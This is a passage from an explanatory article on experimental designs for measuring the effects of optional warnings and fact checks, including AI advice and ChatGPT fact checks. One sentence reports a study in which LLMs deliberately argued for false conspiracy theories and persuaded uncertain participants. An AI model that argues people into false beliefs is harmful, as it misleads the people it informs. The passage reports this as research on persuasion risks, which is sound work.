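Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used both designs on the same task. They studied AI advice instead of warnings, but the same problem arises because people can consult or ignore the advice. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so they could rule out that participants were sensibly relying on a good source.

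The first four experiments randomly assigned participants to have or not have the option of asking the AI about each question. Comparing everyone who had the option with everyone who didn't gives the offer effect. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of questions without the option and 6% with it. In the second, they declined 44% without it and 3% with it. In the third, Study 2, participants who were not paid for accuracy rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without access to the AI and 76 with it, but access reduced their correct answers from 28% to 10%.

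Study 4, the last of the five, estimated a display effect. It repeated Study 3 but showed the advice automatically. In both studies, a random half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Marcoccia and colleagues also report how many questions participants asked the AI about in Study 3, which makes it possible to divide the offer effect by take-up and compare the result with Study 4:

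| Outcome | Offer effect (Study 3) | Take-up (Study 3) | Offer effect ÷ take-up | Display effect (Study 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no payment | −17.3 points | 88% | −19.7 points | −19.9 points |
| Correct answers, payment | −11.0 points | 76% | −14.6 points | −12.7 points |
| Declined to answer, no payment | −30.0 points | 88% | −34.2 points | −33.3 points |
| Declined to answer, payment | −32.9 points | 76% | −43.6 points | −32.2 points |

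Take-up, the share of person-question pairs in which the participant asked for advice, was so high that offering the advice and displaying it had similar effects. With a button that few people press, the two effects would be less similar. Paying participants for accuracy lowered take-up from 88% to 76%, so the group who asked for advice changed even though the button stayed the same.

The two estimates in the last row are further apart. Participants may have asked the AI mainly about questions they would otherwise have left unanswered, which would make the effect larger on those questions than on all six. The exclusion condition may also have failed. When one person makes several choices, it requires that advice on one question not affect the answers to others, but a participant who had just received a confident reply may have answered the next question more boldly without asking the AI.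 However, the gap is only slightly larger than chance would explain, and the two studies used different participants, so neither explanation is necessary.

### Randomizing a prompt to click

If the platform has already given everyone the button and does not want to remove it, it can randomize who sees a prompt, such as a banner encouraging people to use the button. This is an *encouragement design*. Some users open the warning with or without the prompt, some never open it, and some open it only if prompted. The prompt changes exposure only for the last group, so the experiment measures the warning's effect on that group.

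Suppose the button is live for all 100 users in the example, and a prompt has the same result as the larger button considered earlier: 20 decliners open the warning, take-up rises from 40% to 60%, and belief falls by 1 more point. Dividing the prompt's effect by the rise in take-up gives:

−1 ÷ (0.60 − 0.40) = −5 points

This is the effect on the 20 people whom the prompt persuaded. It does not measure the effect on the 40 original choosers, who would have opened the warning anyway. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity the *local average treatment effect*, where "local" means that it applies only to people whose treatment the instrument changes.

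Prompts require a fourth assumption, that they don't lead anyone to ignore a warning they would otherwise have opened. A pushy banner might persuade some people to open the warning and irritate others into ignoring it. Suppose it persuades 25 decliners but puts off 15 choosers, so take-up rises by 10 points. On average, there are 1.25 fewer believers among the persuaded decliners but 1.5 more among the irritated choosers, so belief rises by 0.25 points. Dividing the rise in belief by the rise in take-up gives an estimated effect of +2.5 points, and a warning that helps both groups appears to do harm. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) proposes using two differently framed prompts instead of one to estimate effects even when some people react this way.

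A stronger prompt raises take-up and so makes the estimate more precise, but Spotify's guide warns that an intrusive prompt is also more likely to change behavior directly, which would violate the exclusion condition. If a prompt barely changes take-up, the evaluator divides by a number close to zero, so small chance differences change the estimate greatly. The estimate may also be biased.

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) used this kind of prompt to study human-made warnings in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. They randomly encouraged Americans to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that displays journalists' reliability ratings beside links to news sites. Among the 3,337 people who completed the second survey, the encouragement did not detectably change average belief in false claims about COVID-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement. Web-tracking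 data from 968 participants also showed no detectable average shift toward more reliable news sites.

Only about 1% of the control group already had the extension, but the figures for take-up in the encouraged group are less clear. Aslett and colleagues report that 95% of the encouraged group passed a first check that the extension was active, and that 80% passed both this check and a later one. Elsewhere, they write that 57% of those in the encouraged group who completed the second survey had installed it. Dividing the offer's effect by 0.57 instead of 0.95 would make the estimated effect on installers two thirds larger. The choice hardly matters here because the offer's effects were so close to zero, but it could matter a great deal for a warning that worked. Participants who installed the extension also didn't necessarily see its ratings. The researchers could not observe how often participants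 saw a rating, and half of the participants spent no more than a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, one of the places where ratings appear.

### Randomizing the default

A platform can also give everyone the same setting and randomize whether it starts on or off. Unlike a button alone, this can show how the warning affects people who would not turn it on themselves but would leave it on.

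*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment of this kind with household electricity prices in Sacramento, California. Under one new plan, electricity cost much more between 4 and 7 p.m. on 12 days each summer. The utility invited one random group of households to join the plan and enrolled another by default, with the option to leave. A control group stayed on the ordinary price. About 20% of the invited households joined, while 96% of those enrolled by default were still in the plan when the new prices began.

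During the expensive hours, the invitation reduced average electricity use by 0.130 kilowatt-hours per hour across all invited households, and default enrollment reduced it by 0.299. Dividing the first figure by take-up gives a reduction of about 0.65 for households that actively joined. Fowlie and colleagues' more detailed calculation gives 0.664. For households that joined only because of the default, the calculation uses the difference between the two groups:

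(−0.299 + 0.130) ÷ (0.96 − 0.20) ≈ −0.22

The paper's own estimate is −0.233, about a third of the reduction among active joiners. The default still saved more than twice as much electricity overall, because it reached almost five times as many households.

The same calculation gives a warning's effect on users who decline it. In the 100-user example, the display effect is −7 points and the offer effect is −4, a difference of −3. If nobody switches the default warning off, this difference comes from the 60% of users who see the warning only because it is the default. The average effect on those users is −3 ÷ 0.60 = −5 points.

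This assumes that choosers react the same way whether they opened the warning or the platform showed it to them. That is plausible for electricity, since a household pays the same price however it joined the plan, but less so for a warning, because someone who clicks wants to know the answer and may skim past the same text when it appears unasked. If choosers' belief fell by 10 points when they opened the warning but only 5 when it appeared by default, the display effect would be −5 points, and the calculation would put the effect on decliners at −1.7 points instead of the true −5.

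## Two fact-check experiments in which both comparisons can be made

To measure the error in an opt-in comparison, researchers need to randomly assign people to two groups, one that can choose to open a warning and one that never sees it. The opt-in difference is the difference in outcomes between people in the first group who open the warning and those who don't. The offer effect is the difference in average outcomes between the two whole groups. Dividing it by the share of the first group who open the warning gives the average effect on those who open it. If the offer affects outcomes only by leading people to open the warning (the exclusion condition), the rest of the opt-in difference is selection bias.

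Two experiments on fact checks include people who chose to see the check, people who chose not to, and people who were shown it without being given a choice. One tested ChatGPT's checks of American headlines, and the other tested human-made checks of claims by French politicians.

### ChatGPT's fact checks of 40 headlines

DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 U.S. participants the same 40 real political news stories. Half were true and half false, and each half had as many stories favorable to Democrats as to Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would consider sharing it online. The researchers separated the questions because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

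Each question had four groups. A control group saw only the headlines. A "forced" group also saw ChatGPT's fact check under every headline. An "optional" group was asked "Would you like ChatGPT to help you verify the headline?" with each headline and saw the same fact check if they answered yes. A fourth group saw fact checks written by people. The first three groups had between 241 and 269 members each and took part in March 2023.

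The fact checks came from the free version of ChatGPT available in January 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers queried it once about each headline. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers for 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzes the control and forced groups, counts uncertain answers as mistakes and reports an accuracy of 52%. Restricting the model to "true" or "false" did not help much. When DeVerna and colleagues later did this with a 2024 version of GPT-3.5, it labeled 13 of the 20 true headlines false.

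Neither forced nor optional use of these checks improved discernment. Compared with the control group, belief discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower in the forced group (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9) and 0.3 points lower in the optional group (−5.5 to 5.0). Sharing discernment was 0.4 points lower in the forced group and 0.7 points lower in the optional group, differences that chance could easily explain.

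The average for the forced group hides larger changes for some headlines. Seeing the checks lowered belief by 12.8 points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and raised it by 9.1 points for the two false headlines on which ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer. Participants seem to have taken an uncertain answer as mild support for the headline.

The human fact checks raised belief discernment by 18.1 points and sharing discernment by 9.0, almost entirely by making participants more willing to believe and share true headlines. This does not show that people trust humans more than AI, because the researchers did not tell participants who had written the human checks. Those checks were also always right, opened with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers recruited this group a year after the others, so they did not randomly assign participants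 to see human checks or ChatGPT's.

### Belief in false headlines

Participants in the optional group opened an average of 21.6 of the 40 checks (54% take-up) when the question was about belief, and 23.8 (about 60%) when it was about sharing. The table shows the results for false headlines in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. Standard errors are about half the size of the margins of error used so far.

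| Comparison, false headlines only | Belief | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in minus opt-out, within the optional group | +24.3 (3.9) | +30.5 (3.9) |
| Optional group minus control group (offer effect) | +0.5 (3.0) | −0.8 (3.1) |
| Forced group minus control group (display effect) | +3.5 (3.0) | +4.9 (2.9) |
| Offer effect ÷ take-up (effect on choosers) | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Selection bias that this implies | +23.4 | +31.8 |

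The top three rows come from DeVerna and colleagues' regressions, which adjust for age and education. The opt-in row covers the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT called false. The figures for the other two false headlines are almost the same. Without the adjustment, the opt-in differences are larger, at 29 points for belief and 38 for sharing. The last two rows are new calculations from the published figures.

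Participants believed false headlines far more often when they had opened the check than when they had not. Someone who saw only the optional group might conclude that ChatGPT's fact checks made people believe false news. But average belief in false headlines was nearly the same in the optional group as in the control group. Dividing the offer effect by take-up gives

+0.5 ÷ 0.54 ≈ +0.9 points

as the effect on choosers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +12. If the exclusion condition holds, most of the 24-point gap is therefore selection bias. Even an effect of +12 points, at the top of the interval, would explain only about half of the gap.

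The interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and real harm. The experiment is much more informative about the error in the opt-in comparison than about the effect of the checks, because the error is so large.

The exclusion condition could fail here in two ways. The repeated offer to verify headlines might make participants more skeptical of the ones they didn't check. Participants might also learn from the checks they opened, for example by noticing how often ChatGPT answered "false", and apply the lesson to other headlines. It is possible to work out how large such an influence would have to be to explain the gap without any selection bias. The opened checks would have to raise belief by about 12 points while the offer lowered belief in the unchecked headlines by about 13:

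0.54 × 11.7 + 0.46 × (−12.6) ≈ +0.5

The two changes would then nearly cancel in the group average but produce a gap of 24.3 points within the group. This is hard to believe, because ChatGPT had called almost all of these headlines false, and showing its checks to everyone raised belief by an estimated 3.5 points, not 12. A smaller failure of the exclusion condition would change the estimated selection bias but leave most of it.

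DeVerna and colleagues' supplementary tables also show how counting answers instead of people can produce false precision. One table gives the 24.3-point difference a standard error of 3.9 points, and another gives it a standard error of 1.3. The smaller figure appears to come from treating each participant's 40 answers as independent. Likewise, the forced checks seem to raise belief by 2.9 points in the false headlines that ChatGPT correctly identified, with a standard error of 1.0 by one method and 3.0 by the other. The researchers left this apparent harm out of their main results because the simpler comparison of averages did not support it.

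### Why people who opened the checks believed more false headlines

A likely explanation is that participants in the optional group were told they could ask ChatGPT for help if they were unsure. Anyone who followed this advice would have opened checks on headlines they couldn't judge and skipped the ones they recognized as false. Few participants would then have believed the false headlines they skipped, whatever effect the checks had.

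The results for true headlines fit this explanation. When participants had not opened the check, they believed the true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about more often than the false headlines it had identified, by 52 percentage points. When they had opened it, the difference was only 30 points. Participants who opened checks were therefore worse at telling true headlines from false ones, as people who are unsure would be, and not simply more inclined to believe everything. ChatGPT's uncertain answers probably did not cause this, since showing them to everyone hardly changed belief in those true headlines.

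DeVerna and colleagues suggest instead that participants may already have made up their minds and wanted to confirm their opinion or catch the AI making a mistake. The researchers did not ask participants for their reasons, so the results cannot distinguish these motives from uncertainty.

The results for sharing were different. Participants were more willing to share headlines whose checks they had opened, by 24 to 34 points, whether the headline was true or false and whatever ChatGPT had concluded. The verdicts "true", "false" and "unsure" are unlikely to have all increased sharing by such similar amounts. A simpler explanation is that some participants were generally more willing to take part. The offer of a check and the question about sharing both had yes-or-no answers, so participants who tend to say yes would have opened more checks and agreed to share more headlines.

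The randomized and opt-in comparisons also differ widely for sharing. The effect of the offer was −0.8 points, and dividing it by take-up gives −1.3 points, with an interval of roughly −12 to +9. The opt-in difference was 30.5 points, more than three times the top of that interval.

### True headlines that ChatGPT called false

For one set of headlines, the opt-in comparison and the randomized comparison point the same way. ChatGPT wrongly called four true headlines false. Participants who opened these checks believed the headlines 20 points less often than those who didn't, and the forced group believed them 12 points less often than the control group. (Both figures come from the regressions. The differences between simple averages are 17 and 13 points.)

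This agreement does not show that the opt-in comparison works when a check has a strong effect, because the two figures measure different things. The 12-point drop is a display effect, averaged over choosers and decliners, and DeVerna and colleagues do not report the offer effect for these four headlines. If choosers and decliners reacted equally to the mistaken checks, the effect on choosers was −12 points and selection bias added another −8. If only choosers reacted, the effect on them was −12 ÷ 0.54 ≈ −22 points, and selection bias was about +2. The published results do not show which case is closer to the truth, or whether the opt-in comparison exaggerated the harm.

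Only the randomized comparison makes it reasonable to conclude that the mistaken checks reduced belief. An analyst with only the optional group would see a 20-point drop in belief for these headlines and a 24-point rise for false ones, and could not tell that the drop reflects a real effect while the rise is mostly selection bias. For sharing, the two comparisons no longer agree. Participants who opened the mistaken checks were 24 points more willing to share the headlines, while displaying the checks to everyone changed sharing by only about 1.5 points.

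### DeVerna and colleagues' conclusions about optional checks

DeVerna and colleagues recognize the problem with the opt-in comparison, writing that the behavior of the optional group "revealed a strong selection bias." The calculations above support that reading and quantify the bias.

The researchers also conclude that some participants disregarded the checks, since many still believed headlines that ChatGPT had just told them were false. That is plausible, and it is consistent with an average effect near zero among participants who chose to open the checks. But the average would also be near zero if some participants came to doubt a false headline and about as many came to believe it. The researchers did not record what participants believed before they opened a check, so we cannot tell from the optional group's answers which of these happened.

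DeVerna and colleagues judge that offering checks in this way is unlikely to help. The best evidence for this is the comparison between the optional and control groups, which showed almost no change in discernment. The far more striking difference between participants who opted in and those who opted out adds nothing to that evidence.

### Fact checks by newer models

The checks that had a small effect came from a January 2023 chatbot that was unsure about most true headlines. Newer models can search the web, and experiments with them have found clearer benefits. The survey experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand described earlier found that LLM fact checks made beliefs more accurate overall. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* reports two experiments with 705 participants and a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and live web searches. After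 questioning the chatbot, participants trusted true headlines more and false headlines less, even when its political leaning was opposed to theirs.

The chatbot also changed participants' trust when it was wrong or inconclusive, much as the old ChatGPT's mistaken and uncertain answers had done in the forced group. Better accuracy makes such cases rarer, but people still seem to follow bad answers. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested LLMs that deliberately argued for a false conclusion. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and the researchers randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against it. Starting with uncertain people avoided comparing committed believers with skeptics, who differ in many other ways. The LLMs could persuade people to believe the theories.

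The newer GPT-5.1 experiments do not estimate the effect of an optional check, because every participant had to ask the chatbot at least one question about each headline before rating it again. This is closer to a display design, but no separate group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings could come from rating the same headline again.

Better fact checks would not fix the opt-in comparison either. Suppose a current model's checks lowered belief in false headlines by 10 points among people who chose to open them, and the same kinds of people opened them as in 2023. The selection bias would still be about +23 points, so belief would be about 13 points higher among people who opened the checks than among those who didn't. The bias could shrink or grow if a better model attracted different users, but an evaluator couldn't tell whether it had changed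 from the opt-in difference alone.

### Two political claims and 2,537 French Facebook users

In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, comparing users who opted in with users who opted out makes a fact check with little measurable effect look harmful. An experiment from France shows that this comparison can also make an effective fact check look harmful.

For *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (2022), Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev recruited 2,537 French Facebook users of voting age in the week before the 2019 European Parliament elections. All participants read two misleading claims by leaders of the far-right party Rassemblement National. Marine Le Pen had said that the European Union wanted 50 million immigrants by 2050, and Jordan Bardella had said that 87% of French laws came from European directives.

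The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of about 846. One group saw only the claims. Another also had to go through a fact check the researchers had compiled from news articles and academic studies. The fact check explained, for instance, that the 50 million figure came from a forecast of how much Europe's working population would shrink without immigration. The third group could choose whether to read the same fact check.

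Afterwards, participants said whether they wanted to share the claims on their own Facebook page. Those who said yes saw a Facebook share button. Clicking it is the main measure of sharing here, and it is closer to real behavior than a survey answer. Of the 302 people who said they wanted to share, 82 clicked. Nothing appeared on Facebook until they clicked again on another page, which 21 of them did.

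| Outcome | Claims only | Fact check imposed | Fact check optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they wanted to share the claims | 14.7% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Clicked the share button | 4.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The fact check reduced clicks on the share button by almost half, whether participants had to read it or could choose to. The display effect was −2.0 points (standard error 0.6), and the offer effect was −2.1 points (standard error 0.5).

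Of the 846 people offered the fact check, only 330 (39%) chose to read it. Henry and colleagues call these people viewers and the rest non-viewers. Viewers shared the claims more than non-viewers did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected in their pre-analysis plan. The published figures imply that about 3.6% of viewers and 1.7% of non-viewers clicked the share button. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the fact check doubled sharing, although offering it had cut sharing by almost half.

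These percentages correspond to only about 12 viewers and 9 non-viewers. The survey software could not record who clicked, so the researchers divided each hour's visits to the linked page by the number of participants who had said yes in that hour, and gave each of those participants the resulting probability as their score. This blurs differences between people who took the survey at about the same time. The gap is clearer for the stated wish to share, which was roughly 16% among viewers and 7% among non-viewers.

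### How Henry and colleagues explain the result

If the fact check worked only on people who read it, it is unclear how offering it could reduce sharing as much as showing it to everyone.

Henry and colleagues tried to estimate how often viewers and non-viewers would have shared the claims without any offer. In the group that saw only the claims, they used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of sharing from 37 characteristics recorded before the experiment. People who voted for Le Pen in the second round of the 2017 presidential election were 7.3 percentage points more likely to click the share button, religious people 5.6 points more likely, and men 2.7 points more likely. People who felt closer to European government than to other levels of government were 3.9 points less likely.

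The researchers then used these characteristics to predict how often everyone else would have shared the claims. The prediction was 5.9% for viewers and 4.3% for non-viewers. Viewers shared 2.3 percentage points less than predicted, a fall of 39%. Non-viewers shared 2.6 points less, a fall of 60%, although they had not read the fact check.

Henry and colleagues conclude that knowing a fact check existed was enough to discourage many non-viewers from sharing. The offer may have led people to infer that the claims were doubtful, or it may have reminded them to think about accuracy. If the offer had either effect, the exclusion condition fails, and dividing the effect of the offer by take-up would overstate the effect of reading the check.

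### A rival explanation that fits the same data

Suppose instead that the exclusion condition holds and the offer had no effect on non-viewers. The effect on viewers is then

−2.1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ −5.4 points

with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to −3. Since 3.6% of viewers shared the claims after reading the check, about 9.0% of them would have shared without it. Non-viewers would have shared at a rate of 1.7% either way.

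| | Henry and colleagues' explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' sharing without an offer | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| Viewers' sharing with the offer | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Effect on viewers | −2.3 points | −5.4 points |
| Non-viewers' sharing without an offer | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Non-viewers' sharing with the offer | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect on non-viewers | −2.6 points | 0 |
| Selection bias | +1.6 points | +7.3 points |

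The experiment observed only the two rows for sharing with the offer. For sharing without an offer, it provides the overall rate of 4.6% in the group that saw only the claims. That group contained would-be viewers and would-be non-viewers, but nobody knows who they were. Both explanations come close to the overall rate:

0.39 × 5.9 + 0.61 × 4.3 ≈ 4.9

0.39 × 9.0 + 0.61 × 1.7 ≈ 4.5

The small difference between the totals is not evidence for either explanation. Henry and colleagues' predictions leave out participants with missing answers, and participants given the option happened to have slightly more of the characteristics that predict sharing. Many other pairs of rates would fit about as well, including some in which the offer had a smaller effect on non-viewers.

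The rival explanation also solves the puzzle about offering and imposing the check. If only 1.7% of non-viewers would have shared the claims, imposing the check on them could prevent little sharing. Nearly all the people it could influence would have read it voluntarily.

The choice between the explanations depends on how far the predictions can be trusted. They are right only if viewers and non-viewers with the same recorded characteristics would have shared equally often without an offer. In Henry and colleagues' online appendix, these characteristics explain about 14% of the variation in who clicked the share button. Much of the rest could come from differences the survey didn't measure, such as interest in the two claims or patience with a long questionnaire. A patient or curious participant might both read the fact check and click through to Facebook. Predictions that miss such traits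 make viewers and non-viewers look more alike than they are. They put viewers' sharing without an offer too low and non-viewers' too high, so non-viewers seem to have reacted to the offer.

The rival explanation does require a lot of unmeasured selection. Viewers would have to be about five times as likely as non-viewers to share the claims if no fact-check had been offered, but the recorded characteristics predict a ratio of only 1.4.

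Another result suggests that the predictions missed something important. Participants who had seen the fact check could also share it, and 3.15% of the group that had to read it clicked to do so. In the group that could choose whether to read it, 3.07% clicked to share it, but only the 39% who viewed it had the opportunity, so the rate among viewers was about 8% (3.07 ÷ 0.39). Henry and colleagues report that viewers shared the fact check more than their characteristics predicted.

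About 39% of the people who had to read the check would also have chosen to, because people were assigned at random. If they shared it at the same 8% rate, they accounted for almost all the sharing in that group, and people who would have declined to read it almost never shared it. Viewers would then be far more inclined to share things than non-viewers, as the rival explanation requires. The evidence is not conclusive, since people may be more willing to share an article they have chosen to read, and people who tend to share fact checks may not also tend to share the claims. Some viewers shared both, perhaps to show their friends how misleading the claims were.

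### Does an offer alone change behavior?

There is good reason to think an offer can affect people who ignore it. Henry and colleagues cite experiments in which just drawing attention to accuracy reduced people's stated intention to share. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found a 19% reduction when participants rated a headline's accuracy, and Fazio (2020) found a 32% reduction when participants paused to consider whether a headline was true or false. Asking people whether they want to read a fact check could have a similar effect.

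These results make some effect on non-viewers plausible, but the effects they show are smaller than the one Henry and colleagues infer. According to their predictions, the offer cut non-viewers' intention to share by 48.5%, while reading the fact check cut viewers' intention by only 13.3%. It would be odd if declining a fact check reduced sharing more than reading it did, though the two groups may react differently. A smaller effect on non-viewers, combined with more selection bias than the predictions allow for, would fit all of this evidence.

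The American experiment doesn't establish whether offering ChatGPT's checks had an effect of its own. Offering the checks changed willingness to share false headlines by an estimated −0.8 points, while showing them to everyone raised it by an estimated 4.9 points. If people who chose to see the checks reacted the same way, the offer must have lowered willingness to share the unchecked headlines by about 9 points to produce the overall change. But both estimates have margins of error of about 6 points, so the data are also compatible with no such effect.

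In that experiment, the exclusion condition is probably safer to assume for belief than for sharing. Everyone who answered the belief question was already judging whether each headline was true, so an offer to verify it did little to draw their attention to accuracy. People deciding what to share may not have been thinking about accuracy until they saw the offer.

A fourth group in the French experiment could have directly tested whether just knowing that a fact check exists reduces sharing. The researchers could have told a random set of participants that a fact check of the claims existed, without letting them read it or revealing the verdict. If this group shared less than the group that saw only the claims, that would show that it does. The test would be imperfect, because turning down a fact check is different from being unable to open one.

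If Henry and colleagues are right, a visible link to a fact check is useful even when few people click on it, and a platform that judges it by clicks will underestimate its value. If the rival explanation is right, the link works only on people who open it, so a platform has to make sure that those most likely to share false claims do. Either way, the offer effect is −2.1 points, because that estimate does not depend on the exclusion condition.

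## Designs that combine free choice with random assignment

Both fact-check experiments had a group that never saw the fact check, a group that had to see it and a group that could choose. With these three groups, researchers can estimate the effect of the fact check both on people who choose to see it and on people who decline.

### No warning, a free choice or a warning for everyone

Suppose the platform in the 100-user example has many more users of the same kind and randomly divides them into three groups:

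| Group | Do choosers see the warning? | Do decliners see it? | Share who believe the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | No | No | 35% |
| Free choice | Yes | No | 31% |
| Warning shown | Yes | Yes | 28% |

The top two rows are the offer design again, and dividing by take-up gives:

effect on choosers = (31 − 35) ÷ 0.40 = −10 points

Between the bottom two rows, only the decliners' screens change:

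effect on decliners = (28 − 31) ÷ 0.60 = −5 points

Rücker proposed a design of this kind for medical trials in 1989. Researchers first randomly divide patients into a random group and a choice group, then randomly assign treatments within the random group (Chahine and Aban, 2024, *Likelihood based inferences for trials incorporating participant's treatment choice*). Rücker wanted to know, among other things, whether a treatment works differently for people who would choose it. In the example, that difference is the gap between −10 and −5.

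Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, argued for the three-group design in political science. Wing and Clark (2017), in *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?*, analyzed it as an instrumental-variable design and showed that it separately identifies the effect of displaying warnings overall, among users who would choose them, and among users who would decline them.

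Both estimates are valid only if the exclusion condition holds. In the earlier example, the button by itself lowered decliners' belief by 2 points, which pushed the estimate for choosers to −13. The same effect would shrink the estimate for decliners to −3, so the experiment would exaggerate how differently the two groups react. As with randomized defaults, the estimate for decliners also depends on choosers reacting the same way whether or not they asked for the warning.

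People might also react to learning that others had a choice and they did not. Chahine and Aban describe a trial of two self-care programs for women with heart disease, in which the researchers avoided this problem by assigning women to the random group or the choice group before contacting them and telling neither group about the other. A platform can easily do the same, since users see only their own screens.

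### Imprecise estimates and changing choosers

Gaines and Kuklinski used the design to study attack ads. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the guide to a software package, reproduces some of their data, including 233 Democrats' ratings of Barack Obama on a 100-point scale. Those who chose to see the ads rated Obama 4.0 points lower than those who declined. But the estimated effect of the ads was a rise of 8.8 points among those who chose them and 1.0 point among those who declined, with standard errors of 9.3 and 6.7. The ads could therefore have helped or hurt Obama in either group, so the data do not show that the opt-in comparison got the direction wrong.

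Detecting a difference between the warning's effects on choosers and decliners takes a very large sample. With 10,000 users split equally among the three groups in the example, the margin of error is about 6 points for the effect on choosers and about 4 for the effect on decliners. The 5-point difference between the two effects has a margin of about 8. The platform could conclude that the warning helps both choosers and decliners, but not that it helps choosers more.

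The people who choose to see warnings may also change from week to week. Leeper (2016), in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, studied 879 Americans whose views on renewable-energy rules had been recorded in an earlier survey. Leeper told one randomly assigned group that a law moving through Congress would affect their bills, and told another that it probably wouldn't affect them. Among participants who could choose between an article for the rules and one against them, 88% of the first group picked the article that matched their earlier views, compared with 63% of the second. An effect measured among people who choose warnings in a quiet month may therefore not apply just before an election, when different people may choose them.

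### Asking people what they would choose

Three groups are enough when the only options are a warning and no warning, but many products offer more than two options. Suppose that, out of 100 users, 30 would pick a full fact check, 30 a one-line label and 40 neither. The platform wants to know whether the people who pick the label would be better off with the full check.

In the free-choice group, 15 of the 30 label choosers still believe the false claim after seeing the label. The data give only a range for how many label choosers would believe it after the full check. When everyone has to see the full check, 28 of the 100 users believe the claim. The free-choice group shows that 12 of those believers are people who would have picked the full check anyway. Anywhere from none to all of the other 16 could be label choosers. Belief among label choosers after the full check therefore lies between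 0% and 53%, compared with 50% after the label. These limits, called *bounds*, are the lowest and highest values that fit the data.

In *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) narrow such bounds by asking all participants in advance what they would choose. Participants then answer some unrelated questions, which makes them less likely to repeat their earlier answer just to be consistent. Finally, a random draw decides whether each person chooses freely or is randomly assigned an option.

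People don't always know or admit what they will do, so the platform can't solve the problem just by looking at everyone who said "label" and was then assigned the full check. Suppose 30 users say "label", but results from the free-choice group show that only 27 of them pick it and 3 pick nothing. Another 3 users say "nothing" but pick the label.

Of the 30 who say "label", 9 believe the claim after the full check. Three of the 30 would really have picked nothing, and between 0 and 3 of the believers could be among them, which leaves 6 to 9 believers among the other 27. Another 3 people said "nothing" but would really have picked the label, and between 0 and 3 of them would believe the claim after the full check. So 6 to 12 of the 30 true label choosers, or 20% to 40%, would believe the claim after the full check. This is 10 to 30 points lower than after the label, so the platform can now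 say that the full check works better for them.

These bounds allow for the worst possible mismatch between words and choices. Taking people at their word assumes no mismatch that matters. Knox and colleagues' *sensitivity analysis* covers the ground in between. The analyst sets a limit on how much average belief after the full check may differ between people who say "label" and people who pick it, then sees how the answer changes as the limit rises:

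| Largest difference allowed | Label choosers' belief after the full check | Effect compared with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 30% | −20 points |
| 5 points | 25% to 35% | −25 to −15 points |
| 10 points or more | 20% to 40% | −30 to −10 points |

Here the full check does better in every row. If the sign had changed at a difference of 2 points, the conclusion would depend on people predicting their own behavior very accurately.

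### Own-side news, other-side news and cooking

Knox and colleagues tried the design on 3,023 American adults in June 2014. Participants said which of four television programs they would choose: a left-leaning political show on MSNBC, a right-leaning one on Fox News, a cooking show or a show about dirty jobs. Later, half of them chose a clip to watch and the other half watched one assigned at random. For their analysis, which covers Democrats and Republicans, Knox and colleagues sorted the clips into own-side news, other-side news and entertainment.

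When they had the chance, most people chose what they had said they would: 91% of those who had said entertainment, 83% of those who had said own-side news, and 78% of those who had said other-side news. People who changed their minds also reacted differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who had said they would choose own-side news and then did gave it an average rating of 0.67, while those who had said entertainment but then chose own-side news gave it 0.60.

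This mismatch undermines the apparent finding that people dislike the other side's news even when they want to watch it. Among participants who said they would choose other-side news, those who had to watch it rated it slightly lower than others rated entertainment. But the bounds for people who would actually choose it are centered on zero, and the result is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows a difference of 0.03 between stated and actual choosers. That difference appears to be between 0.02 and 0.18.

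Among participants who said they would choose own-side news, 74% of those who had to watch it said they were likely to discuss it with a friend, compared with 42% of those who had to watch entertainment. The bounds also show a large effect on people who would actually choose own-side news.

The lesson for evaluators of warnings is to keep a free-choice group. Only asking people "Would you open this?" is cheaper, but it doesn't show how often they do something other than what they say. In this study, the answers were least reliable for other-side news, the option that the fewest people wanted. Few people may want an optional warning either, so their answers about it may be similarly unreliable.

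### Asking how much people would need to be paid

A single choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. Srinivasan (2026), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, measures this strength by asking people the smallest payment they would accept to view something. People who ask for little are the most likely to view it voluntarily.

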